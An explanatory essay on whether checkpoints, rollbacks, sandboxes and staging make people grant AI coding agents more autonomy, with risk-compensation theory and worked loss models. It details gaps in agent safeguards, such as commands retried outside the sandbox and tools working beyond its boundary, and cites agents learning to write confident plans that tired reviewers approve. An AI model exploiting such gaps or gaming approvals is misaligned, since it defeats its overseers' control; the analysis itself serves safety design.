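# Risk compensation from checkpoints, undo and sandboxes for AI agents

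## What checkpoints, rollbacks, sandboxes and staging environments protect

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands and calling online services. Some of their mistakes delete things, so developers have added protective features, most of which come from older software practice. A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to, and a rollback restores it. A sandbox limits what the agent can read, change or contact. A staging environment is a copy of a live system where people try changes first. Researchers who study cars, helmets and other safety equipment have asked for decades whether people take more risks when they feel protected, a response they call risk compensation. With agents, people would take more risk by granting more autonomy. Autonomy here means how much an agent may do without a person approving or watching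 each step, including which systems it can reach.

Suppose a developer maintains the website of a small mail-order firm. The code has grown untidy, and she wants a coding agent to split one enormous file into modules, move and rename a few hundred other files, change the layout of two database tables and get the tests passing again. The job will take hours and she would rather not watch, so before she leaves for the evening she has to decide how much to let the agent do.

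In Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a language model reads the task and picks a tool, then uses each result to pick the next one. Some tools edit files directly. Another runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a machine, from moving a file to wiping a database. Connectors reach outside services, such as a payment provider.

In Manual mode, the most cautious setting, the agent stops and shows the user a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A night of restructuring could produce hundreds of these prompts with nobody at the desk to answer them. Even when somebody is there, prompts become less effective with repetition. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to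 what they approve.

She can raise the agent's autonomy in several ways, and they are worth keeping apart:

- **Fewer approvals.** An "accept edits" mode lets file changes through without a prompt. Auto mode drops routine prompts and has a second AI model, a classifier, review actions. A bypass mode drops nearly every check.
- **Longer runs.** She can leave the agent working overnight, or let it hand parts of the job to subagents, which are further agents working under the first.
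- **Larger tasks.** She can ask for the whole site at once where she might have asked for one module.
- **More reach.** She can add folders, network addresses and credentials, up to the password of the live database.

An agent that never asks for permission but has no passwords may well be less dangerous than one that asks about most things but can access the live database.

She may also start with more autonomy than she chose. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users had to switch on. Recent versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode by default. Its classifier's default settings block many actions, including changes to production systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and pushes that overwrite a project's shared history. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back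 to prompting the user. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety or replace review of sensitive operations. The classifier has to recognise a bad action before it happens, while protective features are for bad actions that no person or system recognised in time.

### Features that reverse damage

Claude Code records a checkpoint when the user sends a prompt, and backs up a file's contents before one of the agent's file-editing tools changes it. If the user later rewinds, Claude Code restores the modified files from these backups and deletes the files the agent has created since the checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. In the terminal product, the user can restore the code, the conversation or both.

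When Anthropic launched this feature, it said that checkpoints cover Claude's edits but not user edits or shell commands, and it recommended using them with version control, the software (usually Git) in which programmers keep a project's history. That limit still applies, and by September 2026 Anthropic also excluded edits by most subagents and files that are links to other files. Checkpoints normally omit edits by the user or a parallel session unless they touch the same files that the current session edits. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the last 100 checkpoints of a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

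Other products have similar limits. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* gives the same warning about shell commands, such as those that delete, move or copy files. Kiro, another coding agent, keeps its checkpoints only until the session ends and does not track files outside the working folder.

This is a problem for the developer with the mail-order site, because restructuring mostly means moving and deleting files, and the usual way to move a file is a shell command. In "accept edits" mode, the agent can run shell commands that remove, move, copy and rewrite files inside the project folder without asking, and checkpoints record none of those changes. If she chose that mode because she could always rewind, she would no longer be asked to approve changes that a rewind doesn't undo. Anthropic's sample code for developers turns on both checkpoints and "accept edits" to refactor a login module.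 The launch post also recommended using checkpoints with subagents, but a rewind now mostly leaves subagents' edits in place. A Git commit made before she goes home would protect much of what checkpoints miss, as long as the agent doesn't alter the Git history.

Her database needs a different feature, the snapshot, which is a copy of the entire contents at one moment. An administrator or a hosting service takes it on a schedule or before a risky change, and restoring means replacing the present contents with the copy. This works only if the copy already exists. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that if an agent deletes a production server with no snapshot or backup, the loss may be irrecoverable. He also lists older techniques that prepare for recovery in the same way, such as journals that log each operation before it takes effect, data stores that keep every earlier version, and read-only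 backups.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy work done since it was taken. If an agent damages a table at nine and the developer restores the six o'clock copy at midnight, she also erases every order customers placed after six. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested the same problem with files. They had an agent edit a file, in some scenarios had another writer change it afterwards, and then tried three ways of recovering. Restoring the whole saved file brought back the starting text every time, but destroyed the other writer's work in both scenarios that included any. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current versions kept both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and did not go ahead when they overlapped. In a database, undoing the agent's work by dropping a table it had created could erase a row somebody had since added, even though the database then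 looked just as it had before the agent acted. These were small synthetic tests with no simultaneous writing, so they show that the failure can occur but not how often it does.

The same paper gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent restoring it must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Checkpoints and snapshots address the first condition and access rights address the second, but no backup can help once the third has been broken.

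Compensating actions are for steps like that. A compensating action is a second action that makes up for one that nobody can erase. Suppose that the agent, testing the new checkout page, charges forty real cards and sends forty confirmation emails. The firm can refund the charges and write to apologise, but the customers will still have read the first email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts the distinction formally. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

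exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

that is, doing *a* and then its inverse comes to the same as doing nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some other action, comp(*a*), leaves the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive.

The method goes back to the "saga" that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. A developer breaks a long job into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and writes a compensating step for each in advance (C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on). If the job fails after T₃, the software runs C₃, then C₂, then C₁. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents but notes that some side effects have no compensation. It also notes that when several agents work at once, their actions interleave, so undoing one agent's steps may require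 coordination with the others.

It is hard to say how much of an agent's work falls in each class. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in their most severe class, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and when one of the two reviewed a sample of 148, he agreed with only 75, mostly because he wanted a higher class. The counts also don't show how often agents call each tool. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, and reversal of outside effects, such as payments, in even fewer.

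### Features that limit its reach

A sandbox prevents some damage rather than undoing it, so it helps even when nobody notices that anything went wrong. The sandbox that Anthropic builds into Claude Code applies to shell commands, which the operating system runs in a restricted environment. A command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list of allowed addresses, which starts empty. These limits apply regardless of why the model ran the command, and they also cover any program the command starts.

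A sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. An agent hijacked by hostile text could send out the user's secret keys if its network access were not limited. If only network access were limited, the agent could alter the system to regain it.

The sandbox has gaps of its own:

- It is off by default, and it does not run on Windows outside a Linux layer.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.
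- Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks them.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user gets a prompt for that, but an earlier rule that allows the command also lets the retry through.
- The agent's file-editing tools, its connectors and the scripts that run automatically around it all work outside the boundary. So does computer use, in which the agent operates the screen: according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, that happens on the user's actual desktop.

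The University of Vermont tells staff in its guidance that an agent can reach the same files through its file tools or the shell, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

Stronger enclosures contain the whole agent. A container is a walled-off environment that shares the host's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and separates the agent more firmly. Anthropic runs cloud sessions in its own virtual machines, where a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the enclosure. It regards the shell sandbox alone as insufficient for fully unattended runs, and tells users who skip permissions to put the entire process in a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper. Even then, anything the agent can read can leak through any permitted network route, and the agent can ruin any project folder it can write to. Damage to the project folder is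 most of the risk for the developer in the example, since the agent's job is to change the project.

The sandbox also differs from a checkpoint in that its settings panel offers an auto-allow mode, which lets most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the boundary as replacing the prompt. A user who chooses this mode accepts more autonomy and more protection in one click, so it would be odd to call the added autonomy an unintended reaction to the protection.

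A staging environment limits what an agent can reach by giving it a copy of the website and its database, with separate passwords. The agent makes and tests its changes on the copy, and a person reviews the result and, if satisfied, applies the same changes to the live site. Tests can miss problems that depend on conditions the copy does not reproduce, such as the volume of traffic or the odd records that only real customers create. The agent can also affect the real world through anything the copy shares with the original. For example, a staging site that still holds the live payment key can charge real cards. Staging also does not protect the last step, when the changes are moved to the live site.

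### What each feature covers

A feature's protected scope is the set of harms it can actually prevent or reverse. The Claude Code details in the first, third and fourth rows are based on Anthropic's autumn 2026 documentation.

| Feature | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who must set it up |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| File checkpoint (Claude Code) | Changes that the agent's own file-editing tools make in a session | Shell commands, most subagent edits, linked files, databases, anything off the machine | Nobody in the terminal product; developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's toolkit must switch it on |
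| Database snapshot | The full contents of the database at one moment | Everything written since, including other people's work; data that has already leaked | An administrator or hosting service, before the damage |
| Shell sandbox (Claude Code) | Writes outside permitted folders and contact with unlisted addresses, for shell commands | The project itself; file tools, connectors and computer use; readable passwords; commands that run outside it | The user or an administrator |
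| Container, virtual machine or cloud session | The same kinds of limit, for the whole agent | Any folder or credential that the user lets in; leaks over permitted network routes | The user or organisation; Anthropic for its own cloud sessions |
| Staging environment | Errors that show up on the copy | Errors that need live data or traffic; outside services that the copy shares; the move to the live site | The team that runs the system |
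| Compensating action | Effects with a known and acceptable remedy, such as a refund | Disclosure; harm that occurs before the remedy; steps for which nobody wrote one | The developer of each tool or workflow, in advance |

File checkpoints take no effort, but their scope is narrow. Somebody has to set up the other protections in advance, and a user who sees a rewind menu may not know which ones are in place. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate graphical programs. To avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility", its rollback window marks the effects that it cannot reverse.

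The developer still has to decide how much to let the agent do before she leaves. Without checkpoints or a sandbox, she might have done the job in pieces over a week, reading each change. With them, she might work the same way and be safer, or she might give the agent the whole site overnight, along with the database password. Does she allow more because the features exist? If she does, the agent has more chances to cause the harms that those features do nothing to prevent.

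## Why protection can lead people to accept more risk

Three well-known explanations of why people with protection might accept more risk come from economics, psychology and insurance. In all three, protection can change behaviour, but they differ on how much and on who ends up worse off.

### When mistakes become cheaper

In the 1960s, new rules made seat belts and other safety equipment compulsory in American cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them.

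Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains Peltzman's argument. Drivers want to stay alive, but they also want what Peltzman called "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. More intensity means a higher probability of death. A seat belt lowers that probability at any given intensity. If a driver went on as before, her probability of death would fall by the amount engineers calculated. Peltzman expected her to drive somewhat more intensely instead, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Her probability of death would then fall by less, though it might still end up well below where it started. His theory does not predict how much of the benefit she will give up.

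The developer with the mail-order site wants the agent to do more work without her watching. Each unattended task carries some risk of damage, and a checkpoint makes that damage easier to repair. Later researchers widened "driving intensity" to include decisions such as letting a teenager drive or setting out in bad weather. Her equivalents would be handing the agent a job she would once have kept for herself, or letting it work on the night before a big sale.

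People can accept more risk when they are protected without being careless or confused. David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, describes the effect in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* as an application of the law of demand. He gives a family example in which less protection led to more caution. On a drive in the early 1990s, his daughter wanted to unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book from the back, and he slowed from at least 65 miles per hour to 55 while she did it. Under the law of demand, people buy more when the price falls, but they don't necessarily buy so much more that their total spending goes up.

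Peltzman concluded that drivers had cancelled the whole benefit of the car safety rules, but later researchers have disputed this. He told Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that the work was "primitive", but that his critics dispute the size of the response, not the basic theory.

### When people keep to a target

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the much stronger prediction that a safety device would reduce accidents only until people adjusted to it, unless it also changed how much risk they were willing to accept. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk that they accept in return for what they get from an activity. They compare this target with the risk they perceive and adjust their behaviour until the two match. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a room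 for a while, but the heating then brings it back to the set temperature.

The encyclopaedia describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly. If only worry about health limits smoking, smokers will smoke twice as many, and each smoker's risk of death will stay the same. Some people who would have quit will keep smoking, and some who would never have started will start. Deaths from smoking will therefore rise, though Wilde expected people to compensate by dropping other unhealthy habits.

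In Wilde's theory, people keep their risk constant per unit of time, not per cigarette or per mile. Suppose the developer is used to losing about a day's work each month to the agent's mistakes. If checkpoints halve the loss from each task, Wilde would expect her to expand the agent's work until she was again losing about a day a month.

Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, list three ways people might cancel out a change in risk: behaving differently within the activity, switching to another mode of doing it, and avoiding the risk altogether. They add that this model has little empirical support. A user who feels safer might review less of the agent's work, move to a more autonomous mode, or take up a kind of task she had been avoiding.

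A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a good way to measure the target. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, summarises an objection by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik that no result could count against the theory without a separate measurement of the target. If accidents stay the same after a safety measure, the theory's supporters can say the target did not change, and if accidents fall, they can say the target fell.

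### When somebody else pays

Moral hazard is an idea from insurance. Someone with full cover for theft has less reason to lock her car, and the insurer can't see whether she does. Vrolix credits Arrow and Pauly with bringing the concept into the economic literature in the 1960s. Economists distinguish between taking fewer precautions before an accident and claiming more readily after one. Only the first affects how many accidents happen.

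A checkpoint reduces the damage itself, for example by saving the user an evening of repairs, whereas insurance reimburses her for it. With moral hazard, the damage can be as large as ever, but someone other than the person who chose the risk bears it. This can happen when a contractor runs an agent on a client's database, especially if the client can't see how closely the contractor supervises the agent. It can also happen to the mail-order firm's customers. If the agent leaks their addresses, the firm may suffer some embarrassment, but the customers will get the unwanted mail.

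The two mechanisms can also work together. A seat belt protects the driver but not the pedestrian she might hit. If she responds to the belt by driving faster, she gives up some of the safety it added and puts the pedestrian in more danger. File checkpoints similarly protect the developer's code but not the customer whose card the agent charges by mistake.

### Four conditions for compensation

People don't compensate for every safety measure. In *Risky business*, a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund (2000) suggested that they are unlikely to compensate if they do not notice the measure, if it does not affect them, if they have no motive to change their behavior, or if someone tightly controls what they do. He had road users in mind, and the discussion below applies his conditions to agents by analogy.

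The first condition is that people notice the protection. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. A rewind menu is easy to notice, and the developer will remember the first time it saves her work. A hosting company's nightly database snapshot is much less visible, although it may protect something more valuable. A sandbox is obvious to the person who turns it on, but if an administrator turned it on, an employee may notice it only when a command fails. The most visible protection may therefore have a narrow scope, as file checkpoints do.

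Hedlund's second condition is that the measure affects people, by changing either how they do the task or how safe they feel. Elvik proposed a related rule, that people adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make accidents less severe. By that rule, a sandbox, which prevents some damage, should produce more compensation than a checkpoint, which only makes damage easier to repair. But the rule is usually explained by feedback. Drivers feel better brakes every time they slow down, while most never see their airbag open. Coding agents make small mistakes often enough that a user may rewind to a checkpoint several times in one afternoon, which would give her regular feedback, as brakes do for a driver. She may get none from a sandbox that never has to block anything, unless it also removes permission prompts, a change she'll notice at once.

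Developers have plenty of reason to relax their checks, since approving hundreds of prompts is tedious and takes time. How much they can relax depends partly on how careful they were before. Elvik expected people to adapt more to a safety measure when they had already been adapting to the risk it reduces, as when drivers who slowed down for a narrow road speed up after it is widened. A user who checks every file deletion for fear of losing files can therefore relax much more than one who already runs the agent in bypass mode.

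Bjoernskau points out in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that people need both a motive to change their behaviour and the opportunity to do so. This opportunity is Hedlund's fourth condition, control. A developer working for herself can change modes freely. If an employer fixes the mode and withholds the production passwords, staff can respond to a checkpoint only in smaller ways, such as reading the agent's changes less carefully.

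A self-employed developer with file checkpoints meets all four conditions, while an employee under locked settings fails at least one. But the conditions are only rules of thumb. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks, although nobody had presented it as protection and the task involved nothing it could protect them from. If that result is right, people may compensate without noticing that they feel protected, and in activities that the protection doesn't cover.

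### A small model

Hedlund's conditions help to predict whether people will respond, but not by how much. Some simple arithmetic shows what depends on the amount.

Let *N* be the number of tasks that a user lets an agent do unattended in a month, and let *L* be the expected loss per task, meaning the average cost of the damage over many tasks. Let *e* be the percentage by which *N* rises for each 1% fall in *L*. If *e* is 0, the user ignores the protection and carries on as before. For larger changes in *L*, the number of tasks after the change is

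*N*₁ = *N*₀ × (*L*₀ / *L*₁)^*e*

where the subscript 0 means before the protection and 1 means after it.

All the amounts that follow are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The user starts with 100 tasks a month. Each task has an expected loss of $8 inside the checkpoint's protected scope, such as files damaged by the agent's editing tools, and $2 outside it, such as emails sent to the wrong people. The checkpoint reduces the expected loss inside its scope to $2 and doesn't change the loss outside it. The total expected loss per task therefore falls from $10 to $4, and *L*₀ / *L*₁ is 2.5.

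The last column of the table gives the offset, the share of the expected benefit that the user's response cancels. The expected benefit is $600, the amount she would save if she kept running 100 tasks.

| | Tasks | Total loss | Loss outside the scope | Offset |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Before the checkpoint | 100 | $1,000 | $200 | |
| After, *e* = 0 | 100 | $400 | $200 | 0% |
| After, *e* = 0.5 | 158 | $632 | $316 | 39% |
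| After, *e* = 1 | 250 | $1,000 | $500 | 100% |
| After, *e* = 1.5 | 395 | $1,581 | $791 | 197% |

The total loss after the checkpoint is *N*₁ × *L*₁, which equals *N*₀*L*₀ × (*L*₀ / *L*₁)^(*e* − 1). It is lower than before if *e* is below 1, the same if *e* is 1, and higher if *e* is above 1. The last case corresponds to Henderson's, in which people buy so much more that they spend more in total.

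The checkpoint doesn't reduce the $2 loss per task outside its scope, so the loss there grows in proportion to the number of tasks and rises whenever *e* is above zero. At *e* = 0.5, the user's total loss falls by 37%, but her loss outside the scope rises by 58%. A firm that tracked only its total losses could miss this increase, especially if most of the outside loss fell on customers who never complained.

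In Wilde's theory, *e* is about 1 in the long run because people return to the same total risk. In Peltzman's, *e* is above zero but could be large or small. Moral hazard affects which losses the user counts in *L*.

Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) describes the same outcomes by writing the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers expected, where *f* is road users' response. Here, *f* is the table's offset with a minus sign, so *e* = 0.5 corresponds to an *f* of about −0.39. The chapter avoids the term "risk compensation" because *f* can also be positive. Fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that she could crash and make her more careful. A rewind menu might similarly remind a user that agents make mistakes. If the reminder made *e* equal to −0.5, she would run only 63 tasks, and her losses outside the scope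 would fall to $126.

### When the user misjudges the protection

The users in the table know what the checkpoint covers. Suppose instead that a user with *e* = 1 thinks it also reduces losses outside its scope by 75%. She estimates the loss per task at $2.50, a quarter of what it was, so she runs 400 tasks a month and expects to lose $1,000, the same as before. The true loss is $4 per task, so she loses $1,600, including $800 outside the scope. A user with the same *e* who understood the checkpoint would have run 250 tasks and lost $500 outside the scope.

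Vrolix describes a model by the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, who distinguished objective safety, which is how safe a situation is, from subjective safety, which is how safe people feel in it. In his model, traffic gets more dangerous when subjective safety rises more than objective safety. Painted pedestrian crossings may be an example. Science Serving Society reports a study in which cars hit about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing, at marked crossings as at unmarked ones. It suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behaviour justified.

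Wilde thought that people would correct their estimates as they saw accidents happen, and that a lasting gap between actual and target risk required them to misjudge the risk consistently. Consistent misjudgement is quite likely if the losses inside and outside the checkpoint's scope differ in frequency and size. Suppose the $8 loss inside it comes from a one-in-ten chance of an $80 loss, which the checkpoint reduces to $20, while the $2 loss outside it comes from a one-in-5,000 chance of a $10,000 loss. In a month of 400 tasks, the user would see the checkpoint limit a loss about 40 times and would have only about an 8% chance of a $10,000 loss, so most months would make her more confident in her mistaken belief.

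The same increase can happen without a false belief about the checkpoint. A user who never thinks about outside losses sees the loss per task fall from $8 to $2, again to a quarter. If she has the same *e* and starts at 100 tasks, she will also run 400. So will a user who knows about the outside losses but doesn't have to pay for them. These three users would be hard to distinguish by their records, but they would need different remedies. A clearer warning could help the first two, but the third already knows about the outside losses.

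### Why an informed user still gains

Higher losses don't necessarily make anyone worse off. A user who understands the checkpoint and bears every loss herself could keep to 100 tasks and save $600 a month. If she runs more, she expects the extra tasks to be worth more to her than they cost. Henderson made this point to Peltzman at the workshop. Driving faster saves time, which a count of deaths and injuries leaves out.

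The model can put a figure on it, with one more assumption. Suppose that the user runs every task whose value to her, after all other costs, is greater than its expected loss. Before the checkpoint, she ran the tasks that were worth more than $10. Afterwards she also runs those worth between $4 and $10. Her total gain is the sum of what she saves on the old tasks and what she makes on the new ones, which is the area under the curve of *N* between the two prices:

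gain = ∫ *N*(*L*) d*L*, from *L* = $4 to *L* = $10.

This comes to $600 when *e* is 0, $735 when it is 0.5, $916 when it is 1 and $1,162 when it is 1.5. So the user who responds most strongly gains the most, even though her losses rise by $581. If all users were like her, there would be no reason to discourage them from giving agents more autonomy.

A checkpoint that a user is free to ignore can't make her worse off if she is well informed and bears every loss. It can do harm only if users misjudge it or pass some of the losses to other people. An article from the Cato Institute identifies the same two problems in safety policy. It argues that regulators should look for cases where people have wrong information about a risk or where the market doesn't make them take it into account.

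Misjudgement does not always cancel the benefit of a checkpoint. The user who mistakenly runs 400 tasks loses $130 on the 150 that cost her more than they are worth, but she is still $786 better off than she was without the checkpoint. This result depends on how much of the risk lies outside the checkpoint's scope. If the outside loss were $20 per task instead of $2, the same mistake would leave her about $2,100 a month worse off than with no checkpoint. She would break even at about $7 per task.

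In *Beneficial safety decreases*, Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) model people with a similar bias, who end up with more risk than they intended. They conclude that a regulator could sometimes make such people better off by making their surroundings less safe. For agents, stating plainly what a rewind does not restore would address the mistake itself without reducing informed users' gains.

If the outside losses fall on customers instead, the user gains about $1,109 from the checkpoint by going from 100 tasks to 400, while the customers' losses rise from $200 to $800. She could compensate them for the extra $600 and still be better off, but nothing in the model requires her to.

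### Assumptions behind the numbers

The most important assumption is that one setting controls the agent's autonomy both inside and outside the protected scope, so the user can't accept more risk to her files without accepting more risk to her customers. If she can set autonomy separately for each action, she can let the agent edit files freely and still require her approval for every email and payment. In the best case, the extra tasks then add no outside losses, which stay at $200 whatever the value of *e*.

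In the model, the added tasks also have the same mix of risks as the original ones. In practice they may well be riskier, since a sensible user probably starts with the work that can do the least damage and moves on to databases and payments later. If the 150 tasks she adds at *e* = 1 each had an outside loss of $5, the total outside the scope would be $950 instead of $500. The added tasks could also be safer. If she had been putting off hundreds of dull text corrections with an outside loss of 50 cents each, adding 150 of them would bring the total to $275.

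Treating *e* as constant is also a simplification. Someone who has handed over all her work has no more tasks to add, so more use would no longer offset further improvements in safety. A driver reaches this kind of limit fairly soon because she has to be in the car. An agent user's limit is probably much higher because she can run many agents at once, even while she sleeps.

Finally, in the model, more autonomy means more tasks. But the developer might keep the number of tasks at 100 and give the agent more access, for example by adding the password to the live database. That would raise the loss per task outside the scope. If that loss rose from $2 to $5 per task, she would lose $500 a month outside the scope, as much as the user who went from 100 tasks to 250.

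## The view that users and developers will spend the protection on autonomy

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Southern California, make the fullest case that easy recovery will make people careless with agents. They call this problem the paradox of safe recovery. Their workshop poster, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, mostly argues for better recovery, but they worry about its consequences.

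In the opening example, a user asks an assistant agent to rent an apartment and allows it to pay a holding deposit and send the required documents. After it pays, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the whole process, and the user loses the deposit.

To remedy such failures, Bhatia and Neuman would write compensating actions into capability tokens, digital credentials that can give an agent authority to take certain actions. Each token that permits a real-world effect would include a compensating action, so that the remedy reaches other companies' agents too. The action could cancel a pending charge but couldn't bring back a forfeited deposit.

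### How cheap recovery could weaken the checks

Software can check with certainty whether an action stays within a budget or a list of permitted files, but it can only estimate whether the action is what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman call this estimate an intent-fidelity score. The agent acts if the score is above a cutoff, and otherwise asks the user or stops. The "developers" in this argument are the people who build the agent, and they choose the cutoff. The programmer with the mail-order site is a user.

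A high cutoff means many confirmation requests, which annoy users and lead to approval fatigue, so developers already have a reason to lower it. They hold back mainly because wrong guesses cause visible trouble. If the software quietly releases a held payment and retries a failed application, much of that trouble disappears. Developers can then let the agent guess, act and fail more often. They get a faster product with fewer interruptions, while other people pay for the computing and infrastructure that constant rollbacks require and bear the wider risks.

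This could happen without any developer choosing to be careless. Developers often adjust cutoffs using feedback and acceptance rates, which Bhatia and Neuman say measure what users tolerate rather than what they wanted. If rollbacks hide the agent's mistakes, complaints will fall, and the figures will seem to justify a lower cutoff. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar loop in training. Tired users approve plans quickly, developers treat the approvals as successes, and the agent learns to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Their paper covers human oversight in general and makes no claim about undo.

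Some of the fall in the cutoff would be sensible. Suppose that each confirmation request costs the user $1 in time and annoyance, and that she always answers correctly. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has understood her, and *C* the cost of a wrong action. Acting without asking is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *C* < $1,

so the best cutoff for *p* is 1 − $1/*C*. If a wrong action costs $20, the agent should be 95% confident before it acts alone. If rollback reduces the cost to $5, 80% is enough. Bhatia and Neuman recommend this kind of adjustment themselves, since they want the required confidence to depend mainly on whether an action is reversible.

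If the developer bears only $2 of the $5, it will choose a cutoff of 50%, at which the agent can impose an expected cost of $2.50 to save the user a $1 interruption. The drop from 95% to 80% is a benefit of better recovery, and only the drop from 80% to 50% is moral hazard. To judge whether a lower cutoff shows that developers have become careless, one therefore also needs to know who pays for the mistakes.

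Bhatia and Neuman call the moral hazard an "architectural hypothesis" and say nobody has measured the effect in agent systems. They also acknowledge that researchers still dispute risk compensation in its original field. They raise it now because they think the AI agent field is rapidly creating the conditions for it.

### Users who delegate more and developers who check less

Bhatia and Neuman concentrate on developers, but users can also respond to easy recovery, by reviewing less or handing over more. In *When you can't press undo again*, Kucharski recalls writing code during his PhD in Mathematica, which then let him undo only once. He became much more careful and planned several moves ahead, as in chess. He is glad that he can now try ideas quickly and look back through old versions, but also that the old limit taught him to look ahead. This is one person's memory of writing his own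 code, but it describes the response that the theory predicts.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, their available time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. A checkpoint lowers the perceived stakes, so it could plausibly lead users to delegate more. Some vendors encourage this response. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* presents strong recovery as what will let companies give agents the most autonomy.

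But users have other reasons to delegate. Fortune (2026) reports that some coders let agents decide more on their own partly because it saves time. One blogger (*Agentics*) got so tired of pressing enter every 30 seconds that they turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, despite fearing that the agent would one day delete everything on the computer. If most users would likewise let agents run without feeling protected, checkpoints will reduce their losses, and extra autonomy will offset very little of that benefit.

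Even when users respond to the protection, their response often isn't moral hazard, because they bear many of the losses themselves. But a developer that lowers the cutoff gets a smoother product, while its users and people who never chose the product bear the losses from its failures.

Users also can't normally see the cutoff, which puts them in the insurer's position. If the developer lowers it, the change affects every user, including those who review everything and those who have no backups. A careful user may keep trusting the agent's judgement about when to ask, even though the agent now asks much less often than it should. For these reasons, the developer's case is the clearer example of moral hazard.

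An economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports the part about incentives. In the model, firms that deploy agents weigh revenue against the costs of operation, checking and liability for harm. As liability approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible level. Firms also have less reason to check better-aligned agents, because those agents do less damage when unchecked. Recovery that limits damage should have a similar effect, although the model does not cover undo. However, a firm in the model that runs more agents has more to lose and therefore more reason to check them.

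Developers also bear some of the consequences of their own mistakes. Users who keep finding errors may switch to another product, and a developer that charges a flat subscription may have to pay for the computing that each retry uses. These pressures are probably strong for frequent mistakes in code and weak for rare harms to third parties. A developer could therefore have a good record on the errors its users see while taking too many risks with everyone else.

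### Do people become careless about irreversible steps?

Bhatia and Neuman also claim that very easy recovery for the reversible parts of a workflow "fundamentally alters how agents and humans treat the irreversible parts." This would be the most serious consequence, because a rollback can't help with those parts, but it doesn't follow from their argument about cutoffs. That argument explains why a developer might require less confidence before the agent reserves an apartment that it can later release, but not why the developer would require less before the agent pays a non-refundable deposit. If developers tied the cutoff to reversibility, as Bhatia and Neuman advise, the cutoff for the deposit would stay high. The user might even read the request to approve the deposit more carefully, having answered fewer trivial ones.

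Easy recovery can lead to more irreversible harm even if nobody treats irreversible steps differently. In the earlier model, this happened because users ran more tasks. It can also happen when an early mistake carries forward. Suppose the assistant acts on weak evidence because it can cancel the reservation, and it reserves the wrong apartment. When it later pays the deposit, the amount and the agency match the reservation, so the payment looks correct. A strict check at that point helps only if it rechecks which apartment the user wanted.

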